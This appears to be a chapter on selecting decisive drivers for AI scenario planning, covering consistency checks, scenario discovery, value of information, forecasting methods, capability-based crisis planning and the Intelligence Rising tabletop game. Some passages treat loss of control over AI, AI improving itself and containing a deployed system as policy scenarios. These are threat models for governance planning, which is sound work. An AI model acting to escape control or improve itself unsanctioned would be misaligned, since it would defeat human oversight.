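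The office's glossary says that axes should be independent of each other, yet its evidence annex describes some relationship for 13 of the 15 pairs of uncertainties. That isn't a fault in itself, because AI adoption really does depend on what AI can do. But it means that six uncertainties give the reader fewer than six separate things to compare. These are the six strongest correlations across the five scenarios, next to the relationship that the office describes:

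| Pair | Correlation | Relationship in the office's annex |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and displacement | +0.76 | More capable systems displace more workers |
| Displacement and cooperation | −0.76 | None |
| Adoption and displacement | +0.73 | Large displacement requires wide adoption |
| Security and cooperation | +0.69 | Global safety standards require cooperation |
| Security and displacement | −0.67 | Secure systems displace *more* workers |
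| Capability and adoption | +0.67 | People use more capable systems more |

These figures measure overlap within a set of five scenarios that experts chose. They don't measure how strongly the drivers are linked in the world, because the five scenarios are not a sample of possible futures.

Labour displacement overlaps most with the other drivers, appearing in four of the six pairs. Two of its correlations seem to result only from which scenarios were selected. Displacement falls as countries cooperate more in this set, but the office gives no reason why it should. A reader who treated the five scenarios as typical could wrongly conclude that unemployment and international conflict go together. Displacement is also lower where systems are more secure, largely because of Take-Off, although the office expects organisations to give secure systems more autonomy and therefore to replace more workers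 with them.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, but they differ by two points on displacement, two on distribution and four on cooperation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of displacement. If a retraining policy works in one and fails in the other, displacement may not be the reason.

The office groups its scenarios into three trajectories by capability and says the scenarios generally assume that higher capability drives higher adoption. It accepts that this could be wrong if access is restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. None of the scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, since the three that score 3 or more for capability all score 4 or 5 for adoption.

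Planners who use only the more capable futures will see little variation in adoption. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for its planning. It still treated how deeply the health system would adopt AI as uncertain, but these scenarios score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption. The department reinterpreted adoption for health and care, asking for example whether it would build British capability or lock the system into a supplier's platform. A hospital plan also needs to be tested against a future in which excellent systems exist but doctors or insurers won't accept them.

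### From 512 combinations to about ten

The Centre for Future Generations started from every combination of its nine true-or-false parameters and looked for ones to discard. It worked upwards from pairs and triplets, and it published four exclusions:

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason |
|---|---|
| No scalable alignment and no automated AI R&D | Misalignment is a smaller risk if systems are less capable |
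| Escalating US-China rivalry and no automated AI R&D | AI would probably not become a national security priority |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement | The combination can't be true while companies lead development |
| Powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails | The Centre wanted to concentrate on cases of misuse |

The Centre doesn't say how many futures these leave, but the parameters fall into separate groups, so the count is simple. Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations, of which five survive. The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement keep seven of eight. Open-weight models and guardrails keep three of four. No exclusion affects economically useful agents, so both outcomes remain:

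$$5 \times 7 \times 3 \times 2 = 210.$$

The exclusions therefore remove 59% of the 512 futures, about the same share as in the UK's first exercise and much less than the 90% that Ritchey calls typical. They remove mostly futures without automated R&D, which made up half of the original set but only 42 of the 210 that remain. This isn't evidence that automated R&D is likely, because counting combinations doesn't measure their probability.

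The exclusions about alignment and open-weight models are based on relevance, and the Centre says that it didn't leave out open-weight models without misuse for being unlikely. Taken literally, the alignment exclusion means that alignment is solved in every future without automated R&D, although by 2025 the world had neither solved alignment nor automated R&D. Leaving alignment blank in those futures would be clearer and would keep the total at 210. The exclusion of an arms race is a debatable judgement about how governments behave, since a government can start a huge AI project in anticipation of automated research.

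Two exclusions don't match the Centre's own definitions. The Centre says it left out powerful open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse. But the pair it excludes is open-weight models with guardrails set to false, which means that the guardrails are too weak to prevent misuse, so it removes the case the Centre wanted to keep. Correcting the pair still leaves 210 futures but replaces 70 of them. Even the corrected pair is a poor match for what the Centre meant to exclude, because the guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, and good safeguards on those don't necessarily stop anyone from misusing an open model.

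The other mismatch is in the definition of a narrow US lead. In the parameter list, it is true if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, but in the explanation of the exclusion, it is true if the US is at least a year ahead. Under the second definition, the Centre would be excluding an American company that is a year ahead of everyone, which is the most obvious kind of front-runner. The first works better, because an American developer can't be a year ahead of all its rivals and less than a year ahead of China. But it also excludes a Chinese front-runner, even though a Chinese front-runner is consistent with it. These may be slips in the write-up that never affected the finished scenarios, but a careful check of pairs should expose this kind of confusion.

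The Centre then sorted the remaining 210 futures into about ten groups. It began with situations that policymakers most needed to consider, such as a conflict between the US and China with automated R&D, a marginal American lead and no treaty. It asked whether changing another parameter, such as open-weight models, would significantly change the story's implications. If not, it covered that variation in a different scenario. This grouping cut the number of futures by about 95%, so it affected which futures readers would see far more than the exclusions did. The Centre acknowledges that some variations were lost.

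Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of them suggested a long standoff, so the Centre wrote an ending for each. Their comments had in effect revealed a missing driver, because none of the nine parameters distinguishes war from a standoff and both endings could have the same nine values.

### Finding a redundant driver

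A driver isn't decisive if the other chosen drivers imply its outcome, and consistency checks are a good way to find out whether they do. Two drivers with two outcomes each have four pairs between them. The pattern of rejected pairs shows how the drivers are related:

| Rejected pairs | What follows |
|---|---|
| None | Neither driver settles the other |
| One | One outcome of each driver settles the other, but the opposite outcome leaves it open |
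| Two with no outcome in common | Each driver always settles the other, so one is redundant |
| Two that share an outcome | The shared outcome can't happen, so its driver is a predetermined element |

The Centre excludes one pair of outcomes, an arms race without automated R&D. This means an arms race requires automated R&D, but automated R&D can occur with or without a race.

Several drivers can also together imply another, even if none does so alone. To check for this, designers can delete the column for the driver they are testing from the list of surviving futures and remove duplicates. If the number of futures stays the same, the other drivers implied the deleted one. If the driver had two possible outcomes and the number halves, the other drivers did not constrain it at all.

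Removing the parameter for economically useful agents halves the Centre's 210 futures to 105, so the other parameters never determine its value. Removing automated R&D leaves 168, because an arms race or unsolved alignment already implies it. None of the nine parameters is fully redundant, but automated R&D comes closest. It is also the one a designer would least want to lose, because so much else depends on it. Designers can use this test to find overlapping drivers, but not to choose which to drop.

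To choose which drivers to vary, designers need to know which ones influence the others. In the invented cross-impact example, deleting cooperation, adoption or both still leaves four consistent futures. Designers could therefore vary only progress and control, and let cooperation and adoption follow in the stories. Control is a better driver to keep than adoption because it influences adoption and nothing in the table influences it. *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices* takes this approach to planning electricity networks, reducing many possible factors to a few external drivers and deriving four scenarios up to 2050. According to the paper, this also keeps the experts' workload small.

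Whether a driver is redundant can depend on how strict the check is. If the designers in the invented example keep the two near misses, they have six futures. Deleting adoption then leaves four, so adoption is no longer redundant.

Designers should run the test on all the futures that pass the checks before choosing a final few. In the five British scenarios of 2026, displacement and cooperation overlap heavily, but the office describes no relationship between them. Replacing one scenario, perhaps with one where displacement and cooperation are both high, would reduce the overlap without dropping a driver.

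### Whether AI has too many interactions

Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, argues that scenario planning works well for a single critical uncertainty, such as the oil price, but that AI involves too many interrelated ones for anyone to easily write coherent, plausible and likely scenarios. IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and puts the number of combinations at 16,777,239. Michel recommends that companies learn by experimenting rather than by writing scenarios.

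His total is roughly the number of ways to pick any group of technologies from the list, and nobody needs to examine them all. Twenty-four technologies form 276 pairs, and if each technology has two possible outcomes, each pair has four combinations to check. That makes 1,104 questions, fewer than the 4,830 that participants in a structural analysis seminar answer in two or three days. Most of the technologies would also become irrelevant once somebody named a decision. Augmented reality, for example, is unlikely to affect whether a ministry should build a data centre.

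Links between uncertainties reduce the number of consistent futures, though Michel treats them as the main difficulty. In the invented example, the four drivers would give 16 futures if they were unrelated, but their influences on each other reduce this to four. Michel also asks too much when he wants scenarios to be likely, since only forecasts need to be. The oil price is an awkward example for him because Shell's managers got little from scenarios that simply varied it.

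He is more convincing when he says that interacting technologies can produce results that nobody would foresee from current trends. A consistency check can only sort the outcomes that people have put into the table. His advice to experiment also suits a company choosing software that it can replace next year, but a ministry has to commit most of the money for a data centre before it learns whether building it was a good idea.

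## Testing whether a driver changes the decision

Consistency checks can show that a driver repeats the others, but a driver that passes them may still not affect what the organisation should do. The strictest of the three conditions for a decisive driver is that it changes which option is best. Designers can test this by comparing the options under each of the driver's possible outcomes, instead of scoring the driver's impact.

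Suppose a ministry can build a data centre for £100 million or rent the same capacity for £120 million. If the world price of chips doubles, building costs £170 million and renting costs £200 million. Building is cheaper in both cases, so the chip price isn't decisive for this choice. Licensing is decisive, because a refused export licence would make building impossible and the ministry would have to rent.

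The ministry can easily do this on paper when there are two options and two outcomes, but with ten uncertain quantities that can each take many values, it needs either a computer model or people's estimates of how much each driver matters.

### Searching model runs for failures

*Scenario discovery* starts from a plan and searches for the futures in which it fails. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define its scenarios as sets of future states of the world in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described a widely used version in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). It works roughly like this:

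1. Build a model that calculates how well the plan does for given values of the uncertain quantities.
2. Run it many times, with values spread across each quantity's plausible range.
3. Mark every run in which the plan misses its goal as a failure.
4. Search for a "box", meaning a range for each of a few quantities, that contains many failures and few successes.
5. Describe the box in words. That description is the scenario.

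The search uses an algorithm called PRIM, the *patient rule induction method*. It starts with a box that contains every run, tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from the top or bottom of each quantity's range, and keeps the cut that leaves the box with the highest share of failures. It repeats this on the smaller box until few runs remain. The slices are thin so that one bad cut loses little and later cuts can make up for it. The analyst then picks one box from the sequence, usually based on two measures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. *Density* is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.

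For example, suppose the ministry runs a model of its data centre 1,000 times with ten uncertain quantities, and the plan fails in 200 runs. PRIM finds a box in which fewer than half of the ordered chips arrive and the best open models trail the best closed ones by more than 18 months. The box contains 150 runs, and the plan fails in 120 of them.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\% \qquad \text{density} = \frac{120}{150} = 80\%$$

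Outside the box, the plan fails in only 80 of 850 runs, or 9%. A wider box might hold 250 runs, 160 of them failures, which would raise coverage to 80% but lower density to 64%. The analyst has to choose between missing more failures and including more false alarms. A third condition might improve both measures, but each added condition makes a scenario harder to remember and use.

The ministry now has two good candidates for axes, chip deliveries and open models, and it didn't have to choose them in advance. It has also learned that a chip shortage is much more dangerous when there are no good open models to run on the chips that do arrive. Participants could easily miss this if they scored the two drivers separately.

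A density of 80% means that the plan failed in 80% of the runs where the two conditions held. It is not the plan's probability of failing under those conditions, because the runs are spread across ranges that the analysts chose, and some of those values may be far-fetched. A box of failures also doesn't prove that its conditions are decisive, because renting might fail in the same futures. To find out, the ministry can test both options in the same 1,000 runs and search for the ones in which renting does better than building.

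Scenario discovery depends on having a model, which AI scenarios often lack. The explainer *Scenario discovery* lists climate adaptation, climate mitigation and water management among the method's uses. An engineer can calculate how a drought would affect a reservoir, but nobody can calculate in the same way when a government would take over an AI developer. The nearest equivalents are models that forecast AI progress from compute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that modest changes to one input of a leading model can move its forecast by decades. In another model, the result depends mostly on assumptions about how far AI can automate research. PRIM would probably pick out those assumptions, and the ministry would learn more about the model than about AI.

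The ministry can avoid some of this difficulty by modelling only its own plan. The cost of a data centre depends on chip deliveries, electricity prices and demand in fairly well-understood ways. The model can include AI progress as a range of values, without a theory of what causes it. A model of a whole country's AI strategy would be much less trustworthy.

### How much a driver tells about a plan

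Designers without a model can ask how much their expectations would change if they learned how a driver had turned out. This is called the *value of information*. Suppose the ministry plans to build its data centre and run an American developer's model there. It gives the plan a 30% chance of failing and worries about two drivers (all the numbers are invented):

| Driver | Probability | Plan fails if it happens | Plan fails if it doesn't |
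|---|---|---|---|
| The US government takes over the developer | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| A cut-off of chips | 5% | 90% | 26.8% |

Each row has to average out to 30%. For the takeover, 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.30. People's first estimates often fail this check, and correcting them is useful in itself.

One measure of how much a driver tells the ministry is the expected squared shift in the probability of failure:

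$$\text{Takeover: } 0.20(0.50-0.30)^2 + 0.80(0.25-0.30)^2 = 0.010$$

$$\text{Cut-off: } 0.05(0.90-0.30)^2 + 0.95(0.268-0.30)^2 \approx 0.019$$

The ministry learns nearly twice as much from knowing whether the cut-off will happen, although the cut-off is only a quarter as likely. If a driver has probability $q$, and $d$ is the difference between the plan's chances of failing with and without it, the expected squared shift equals $q(1-q)d^2$. The variance, $q(1-q)$, measures only uncertainty, and a group that ranked drivers by it alone would set aside a 5% chance of a stoppage in Taiwan. Multiplying the variance by $d^2$ also counts the driver's impact, so a rare event can rank first if it does enough damage.

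Other measures use *entropy*, which is highest at a probability of 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the value of information as the expected fall in entropy:

$$H(p) - qH(p_1) - (1-q)H(p_0), \quad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the present probability of failure, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities with and without the event. The value is 0.032 bits for the takeover and 0.061 bits for the cut-off, so the order is the same. But Dai and colleagues warn that different measures of information can rank the same questions differently.

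None of these measures includes an alternative plan, so they can't show whether the ministry should change its plan. Suppose the ministry could rent capacity instead. If it learned the outcome of a driver before committing any money, it could choose whichever plan was then less likely to fail. The table shows how much this would reduce its overall chance of failure.

| Chance that renting fails | Gain from knowing about the takeover | Gain from knowing about the cut-off |
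|---|---|---|
| 35% in every case | 3.0 points | 2.75 points |
| 40% in every case | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 55% in every case | 0 | 1.75 points |
| 40% overall, but 95% in a cut-off | 2.0 points | 0 |

In the second row, for example, the ministry would switch to renting after a takeover, reducing its risk from 50% to 40%. A takeover happens in 20% of cases, so the average reduction is 2 percentage points. In the third row, renting is so risky that the ministry should build even after a takeover, so the takeover isn't decisive.

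The last row is the most realistic, because cloud companies need chips too. A cut-off would ruin both plans, but building would remain slightly safer. The ministry would then make the same choice with or without a cut-off, even though this driver affects its prospects more than any other.

The answer could change again if the ministry thought of a third option, such as buying the chips a year early, so designers should list the options before they test the drivers. They should also test pairs of drivers that they suspect interact, because a driver that makes no difference on average may still change the best choice when another driver has a particular outcome.

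### Getting the estimates from forecasters

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get the probabilities from people, developed at the Forecasting Research Institute, a US organisation that studies forecasting. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Each then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that probability, usually one event for each of three dates. These events formed the branches of a *conditional tree*.

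The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would remove 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The answer to one about restrictions on compute would remove 0.13%.

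This is decent evidence that interviews produce better questions than choosing them by popularity, but the scores are shaky. They come from eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. They also measure how far people expect to change their minds, which nobody can check until events happen. McCaslin and colleagues propose to start checking in 2030.

Chip controls may still be a good driver for the ministry despite the low score for compute restrictions, because the forecasters were thinking about extinction, not data centres. A designer who borrows the method should replace extinction with the failure of the organisation's own plan.

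The choice of forecasters also matters. In the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI learned most from questions about alignment, while sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. Averaging the groups' results could hide these differences, so an exercise for a divided audience might do better to take one driver from each group. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently. If they do, even a list with drivers from both groups may leave out ideas that one side is using.

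Many of the experts' questions combined two conditions. Of 25 questions about alignment, ten joined alignment to another theme or linked two such themes, such as harm caused by AI and the political response to it. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions have this form. In the data-centre example, too, chip deliveries and open models mattered together. But each added condition makes the event less likely, so the question is less informative unless the event would also have a larger effect.

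The method has since become easier to use at scale. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction together with four of the most informative indicators. Dai and colleagues replaced the experts with language models and the stated expectations with market prices. For each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, they asked eight models to propose an event within a given 30-day period whose outcome would move the price. They then compared the average price in the 24 hours before the outcome with the average in the 24 hours after.

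The best three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. The others did not reliably beat it. This is an imperfect test for scenario work, because a price can move for unrelated reasons on the same day, and an event that matters by 2030 may not matter within a month. Scores rose with the models' general ability, so newer ones may do better. For now, a language model's list of key uncertainties deserves the same checks as anyone else's, even if it sounds sensible.

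### Choices that hold in every scenario

A planner can also reverse the test and look for choices that are good however the drivers turn out. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, borrow a method for this from defence planning. In *capability-based planning*, a capability is something a government can do, such as cutting off access to a dangerous AI model, and not a measure of how capable the AI is. Planners rate each capability against many scenarios without needing to know which is most likely.

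Governments have arguably prepared too narrowly in the past. Influenza topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. In the US, 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials drew from them.

To spread their own scenarios more evenly, Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat and varied three yes-or-no axes within each:

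| Threat | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Whether access is concentrated; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority; whether a human approves the action |
| AI and biology | Intent; authority; concentration |
| AI and cyber attacks | Intent; concentration; human approval |

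Eight combinations for each class would make 32 scenarios, although the paper gives 28 in one place and 29 in another. For each scenario, the team asked whether a capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated the capability's effectiveness and potential harm.

The team then ranked the capabilities under several rules that a government might adopt, such as avoiding harm to third parties or preparing only for the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system qualified in 32%, the highest share.

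If these ratings are right, a government could decide now which institution will lead in a crisis, without first resolving any of the drivers. The power to shut down a deployed system is a better subject for scenarios, because its value varies much more between them.

The number of indispensable capabilities varied as much within each type of threat as between types. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, and one scenario about concentration of power required none. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planners learn more from the axes than from the type of threat. An exercise with one cyber scenario and one biological scenario would therefore miss much of the variation that matters. The type of threat did matter in one respect, since existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber threats than to loss of control.

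The study can't identify which axis makes the difference, because the axes change from one class of scenarios to another. For example, only the loss-of-control scenarios vary whether AI has begun improving itself. The team also rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Some of these capabilities have never been used by any government, so the ratings of their effectiveness are informed guesses.

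Treating all the scenarios equally isn't neutral either. The team preferred the more severe scenarios when several fitted the same combination, and most of the collection is closer to the fastest of the UK government's 2026 scenarios than to the slowest. The method seems more useful than the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and don't hold strongly to their results.

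### Capability, diffusion and takeoff

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues advises planners to prepare for scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation", especially where existing preparations are poor. A government plans for a crisis over Taiwan on this basis without first agreeing on how likely one is. This rule keeps serious but unlikely events that the impact and uncertainty grid may discard. But it is less strict than the test of decisiveness, because a scenario can require preparation that the government should make anyway.

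The review partly deals with this by separating policies that depend on when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) arrives from those that don't. It defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Technical expertise in government is worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if AGI is far off.

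The arrival date would rarely change the decision if governments should always plan for an early arrival. Some people argue that they should, because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues answer that premature rules can favour large companies, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and that the argument could justify almost any precaution. Their answer is convincing for regulation, but less so for hiring experts or monitoring AI progress, which are cheap and easy to reverse.

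The review traces expert disagreement about AGI to three questions. Language models wrote most of its text. The human authors directed the work and checked the claims and citations, and they found invented references and confused concepts in the drafts. The review is a useful overview of other people's arguments, but it isn't independent evidence for any of them.

**Capability.** Sarma and colleagues say that arguably the central disagreement is whether more compute and data will be enough to take present methods to AGI or whether it requires a new approach. Dario Amodei, CEO of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that AI would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan.

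Recent results favour continued progress. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This was above the trend since 2019, in which the length of tasks that AI systems could complete had doubled every seven months. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. The latest systems can do more than either result shows. But these results don't refute LeCun, because a system can improve quickly on tests and still lack something that AGI requires.

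**Diffusion** is how quickly capable AI would change the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this change will be slow, noting that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that past technological revolutions shifted power towards the states that spread a technology widely, not those that invented it. On this view, scenarios that differ only in what the best AI can do vary the wrong driver. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, however, expects very capable systems to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption by themselves.

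The evidence from 2025 mostly supports slow diffusion. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found little effect from AI on the labour market up to early 2024. But the trial tested tools from early 2025, and Aschenbrenner's claim is about systems that did not exist then, so it is also hard to test before they arrive.

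**Takeoff speed** is how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level at the most important mental tasks. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, makes automated AI R&D the main cause of rapid change. Years of progress might then take months, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual process in which weaker systems transform the economy first. His 2018 test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to limit progress even if AI does the research.

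OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself. Anthropic reported that AI tools had substantially increased its researchers' productivity. Sarma and colleagues point out that such reports come from companies with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, and that the best data are private. Faster research might also only maintain the present pace of progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

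These rival views have already influenced published scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations kept automated AI R&D and dropped the uptake of AI, whereas the UK government varied adoption separately. Which side is right depends on the decision:

| Decision | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| When to require security tests | Capability, since a model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it |
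| How much retraining to pay for | Diffusion, since workers lose jobs when employers use AI |
| Whether to wait for more evidence before acting | Takeoff, since a fast one may leave no time to respond |
| Whether to support research and train engineers | None of the three, because these take years and are useful in any case |

Sarma and colleagues support most of these pairings in their policy advice, though they don't pair takeoff with the decision on whether to wait. Governments seem to have the most reason to include takeoff in their scenarios, because it affects the other decisions as well. For example, a ministry can respond to job losses by funding retraining only if the losses happen slowly enough for it to build the programmes. But there is less independent evidence about takeoff than about any of the other drivers.

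For a set of scenarios that ends in 2030, the three questions produce five futures rather than eight, because diffusion and takeoff, as the review words them, matter only if AI has reached roughly human level by then. There are four futures to consider if it has and one if it hasn't. Designers can still vary how widely people use less capable AI, but that is a different driver.

The questions also leave out relationships between actors, such as a state taking over a developer or a supplier losing its export licence, because the review set out to explain why forecasts of AGI differ. The ministry with the data centre would learn little from varying only the answers to these questions. It could use its view of capability to set the range for how far open models trail closed ones, then test export licences separately.

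A driver can change which option is best without changing what a government does. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore recommend using such milestones to prompt a review rather than to trigger a fixed response. Comparing options on paper can't predict whether officials would act on the result, but a tabletop exercise, in which they have to respond under pressure, gives some indication.

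## Choosing what to play in a tabletop exercise

In a written scenario, the author decides the outcome of every driver in advance. In a tabletop exercise, teams play some of the actors, so part of the outcome depends on their choices. Designers therefore have to decide whether to fix each relationship in the rules or the opening briefing, leave it to the players, or have the facilitator decide it during the game.

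Take an exercise for the ministry that wants to build a data centre and needs American export licences for the chips:

| Who settles the licence | What happens in the game | What the exercise can teach |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | The briefing states that the US has refused it. | How the ministry responds to a refusal |
| The players | A team playing the US government grants or refuses it. | What might persuade the US government, and what the ministry could offer |
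| The facilitator | The facilitator announces a decision after hearing the application. | How the ministry copes with the news, and what the facilitator thinks is likely |

Players can explore only the relationships that the designers of an exercise leave to them. If the designers settle a relationship in the briefing, nobody can learn anything new from the exercise about how it might turn out.

When a tabletop exercise is meant to test whether a driver is decisive, its designers should fix that driver in the briefing and leave only the ministry's response to the players. The designers need to see whether the ministry chooses differently when the licence is granted and when it is refused. If a US team decides on the licence, ten games might produce ten refusals and no approvals to compare them with.

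### Four types of policy game

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) summarises four types of policy game that the game designer Elizabeth Bartels described in 2020. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | To bring out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop | Experts act out a developer's loss of control over a model, to find out which actors matter. |
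| Alternative conditions | To compare decisions made under different conditions | Several groups face the same accident, but some believe that a rival is close behind. |
| Innovation | To find options that break with present practice | Teams look for new ways to verify that a rival has paused. |
| Evaluation | To judge players' actions against a standard | Officials respond to a leak while observers check whether they follow the crisis plan. |

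An alternative-conditions game is well suited to testing a driver because the designers control the condition and compare the players' decisions. System exploration is more useful earlier, when the designers are still looking for candidate drivers. A game of one type is a poor way to answer questions suited to another. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, from War on the Rocks, explains that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses.

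Format matters too. In a *decision game*, participants spend an hour or two reading a prompt, saying what they would do and explaining why. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Tabletop exercises fall in between. Testing a driver requires many repetitions, which are easier to run as decision games, but their participants usually don't see the consequences of their choices. For example, they could order a pause and never learn that a rival had used it to overtake them.

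The umpire who rules on the players' moves also affects the result. The umpires of early military games applied complex rules, which they found laborious. According to Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame*, the "free" game, in which an umpire judged what would probably happen, then became more popular. Free rulings suit games about AI, because nobody has reliable rules for how a government would react to a stolen model. But if two umpires rule differently on the same move, nobody can tell whether the driver or the umpire caused the different endings. A test needs at least a written list of rulings for the moves that designers can foresee.

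### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed Intelligence Rising, the best-documented tabletop exercise on AI. It began in 2017 as an unstructured role-play and gained rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. The *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions, including an online game and an educational board game. The designers wanted to explore plausible futures and make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

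In the structured version, four teams play two states and two multinational technology companies. The states are typically the US and China, and the companies might be Google and Baidu. A turn goes as follows:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions. These are open-ended, so a team can propose a treaty, a cyberattack or anything else it can describe.
2. Each team divides its AI research effort among the branches of a *technology tree*, a chart that shows which research has to come before which application.
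3. All the teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.
5. The results change those scores, and the next turn begins.

Teams can take only two actions, so they have to prioritize. A company that wants to strengthen its computer security, negotiate with its rival and lobby its government has to drop one of the three, and the other teams may find out which one it dropped.

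Four teams form six pairs. One pair links the two states, one links the two companies, and the other four each link a company to a state. The structure treats the nine candidate relationships very unevenly:

| Relationship | Who settles it in the four-team game |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer and rival developer | The two company teams |
| Closed and open-weight developers | The players in part, if a company decides to publish a model |
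| Developer and state | The company and state teams |
| United States and China | The two state teams |
| Developer and compute supplier | The rules and the facilitator |
| State and compute supplier | The state team in part, since no supplier can respond |
| Developer and its investors and customers | The rules, through the budget |
| Public and state | The facilitator, perhaps through soft power |
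| Developer and its own AI systems | The technology tree and the facilitator |

The players fully control three of the nine drivers. They can bring up most of the others through a policy action, but then the facilitator has to respond on behalf of any actor no one is playing.

The lack of a compute supplier in the game matters most when one state tries to cut off another's access to chips. Suppose the American team bans chip exports to China. A real chip designer might lobby against the ban, design a slower chip that falls outside it, or sell more to the Gulf states. A memory maker in South Korea would have to consider its own customers and government. In the game, the facilitator has only a few minutes to imagine all of this and will probably reduce it to a delay for China.

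The technology tree is also an assumption. People who expect automated AI R&D to produce very rapid progress would draw a different tree from people who expect shortages of hardware or ideas. The game can show how players behave if a certain kind of progress is possible, but it can't test that assumption.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and his co-authors studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their data are the recollections of the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement asked them structured questions about which storylines and behaviours recurred, what decision-makers ought to know, and how the facilitators' own views had changed. The study lists patterns that these experienced observers remember, without counting how often each one occurred.

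Companies sided with their home governments, forming national blocs. If companies outside the game did the same, scenario designers could use one fewer driver, because relations between an American and a Chinese developer would mostly follow from relations between the US and China. But the game included only two states, so a team called Baidu had an obvious partner. It had no investors in other countries to please, and no European or Gulf government could offer it an alternative. A version with two American companies and a third state would be a harder test of whether blocs form.

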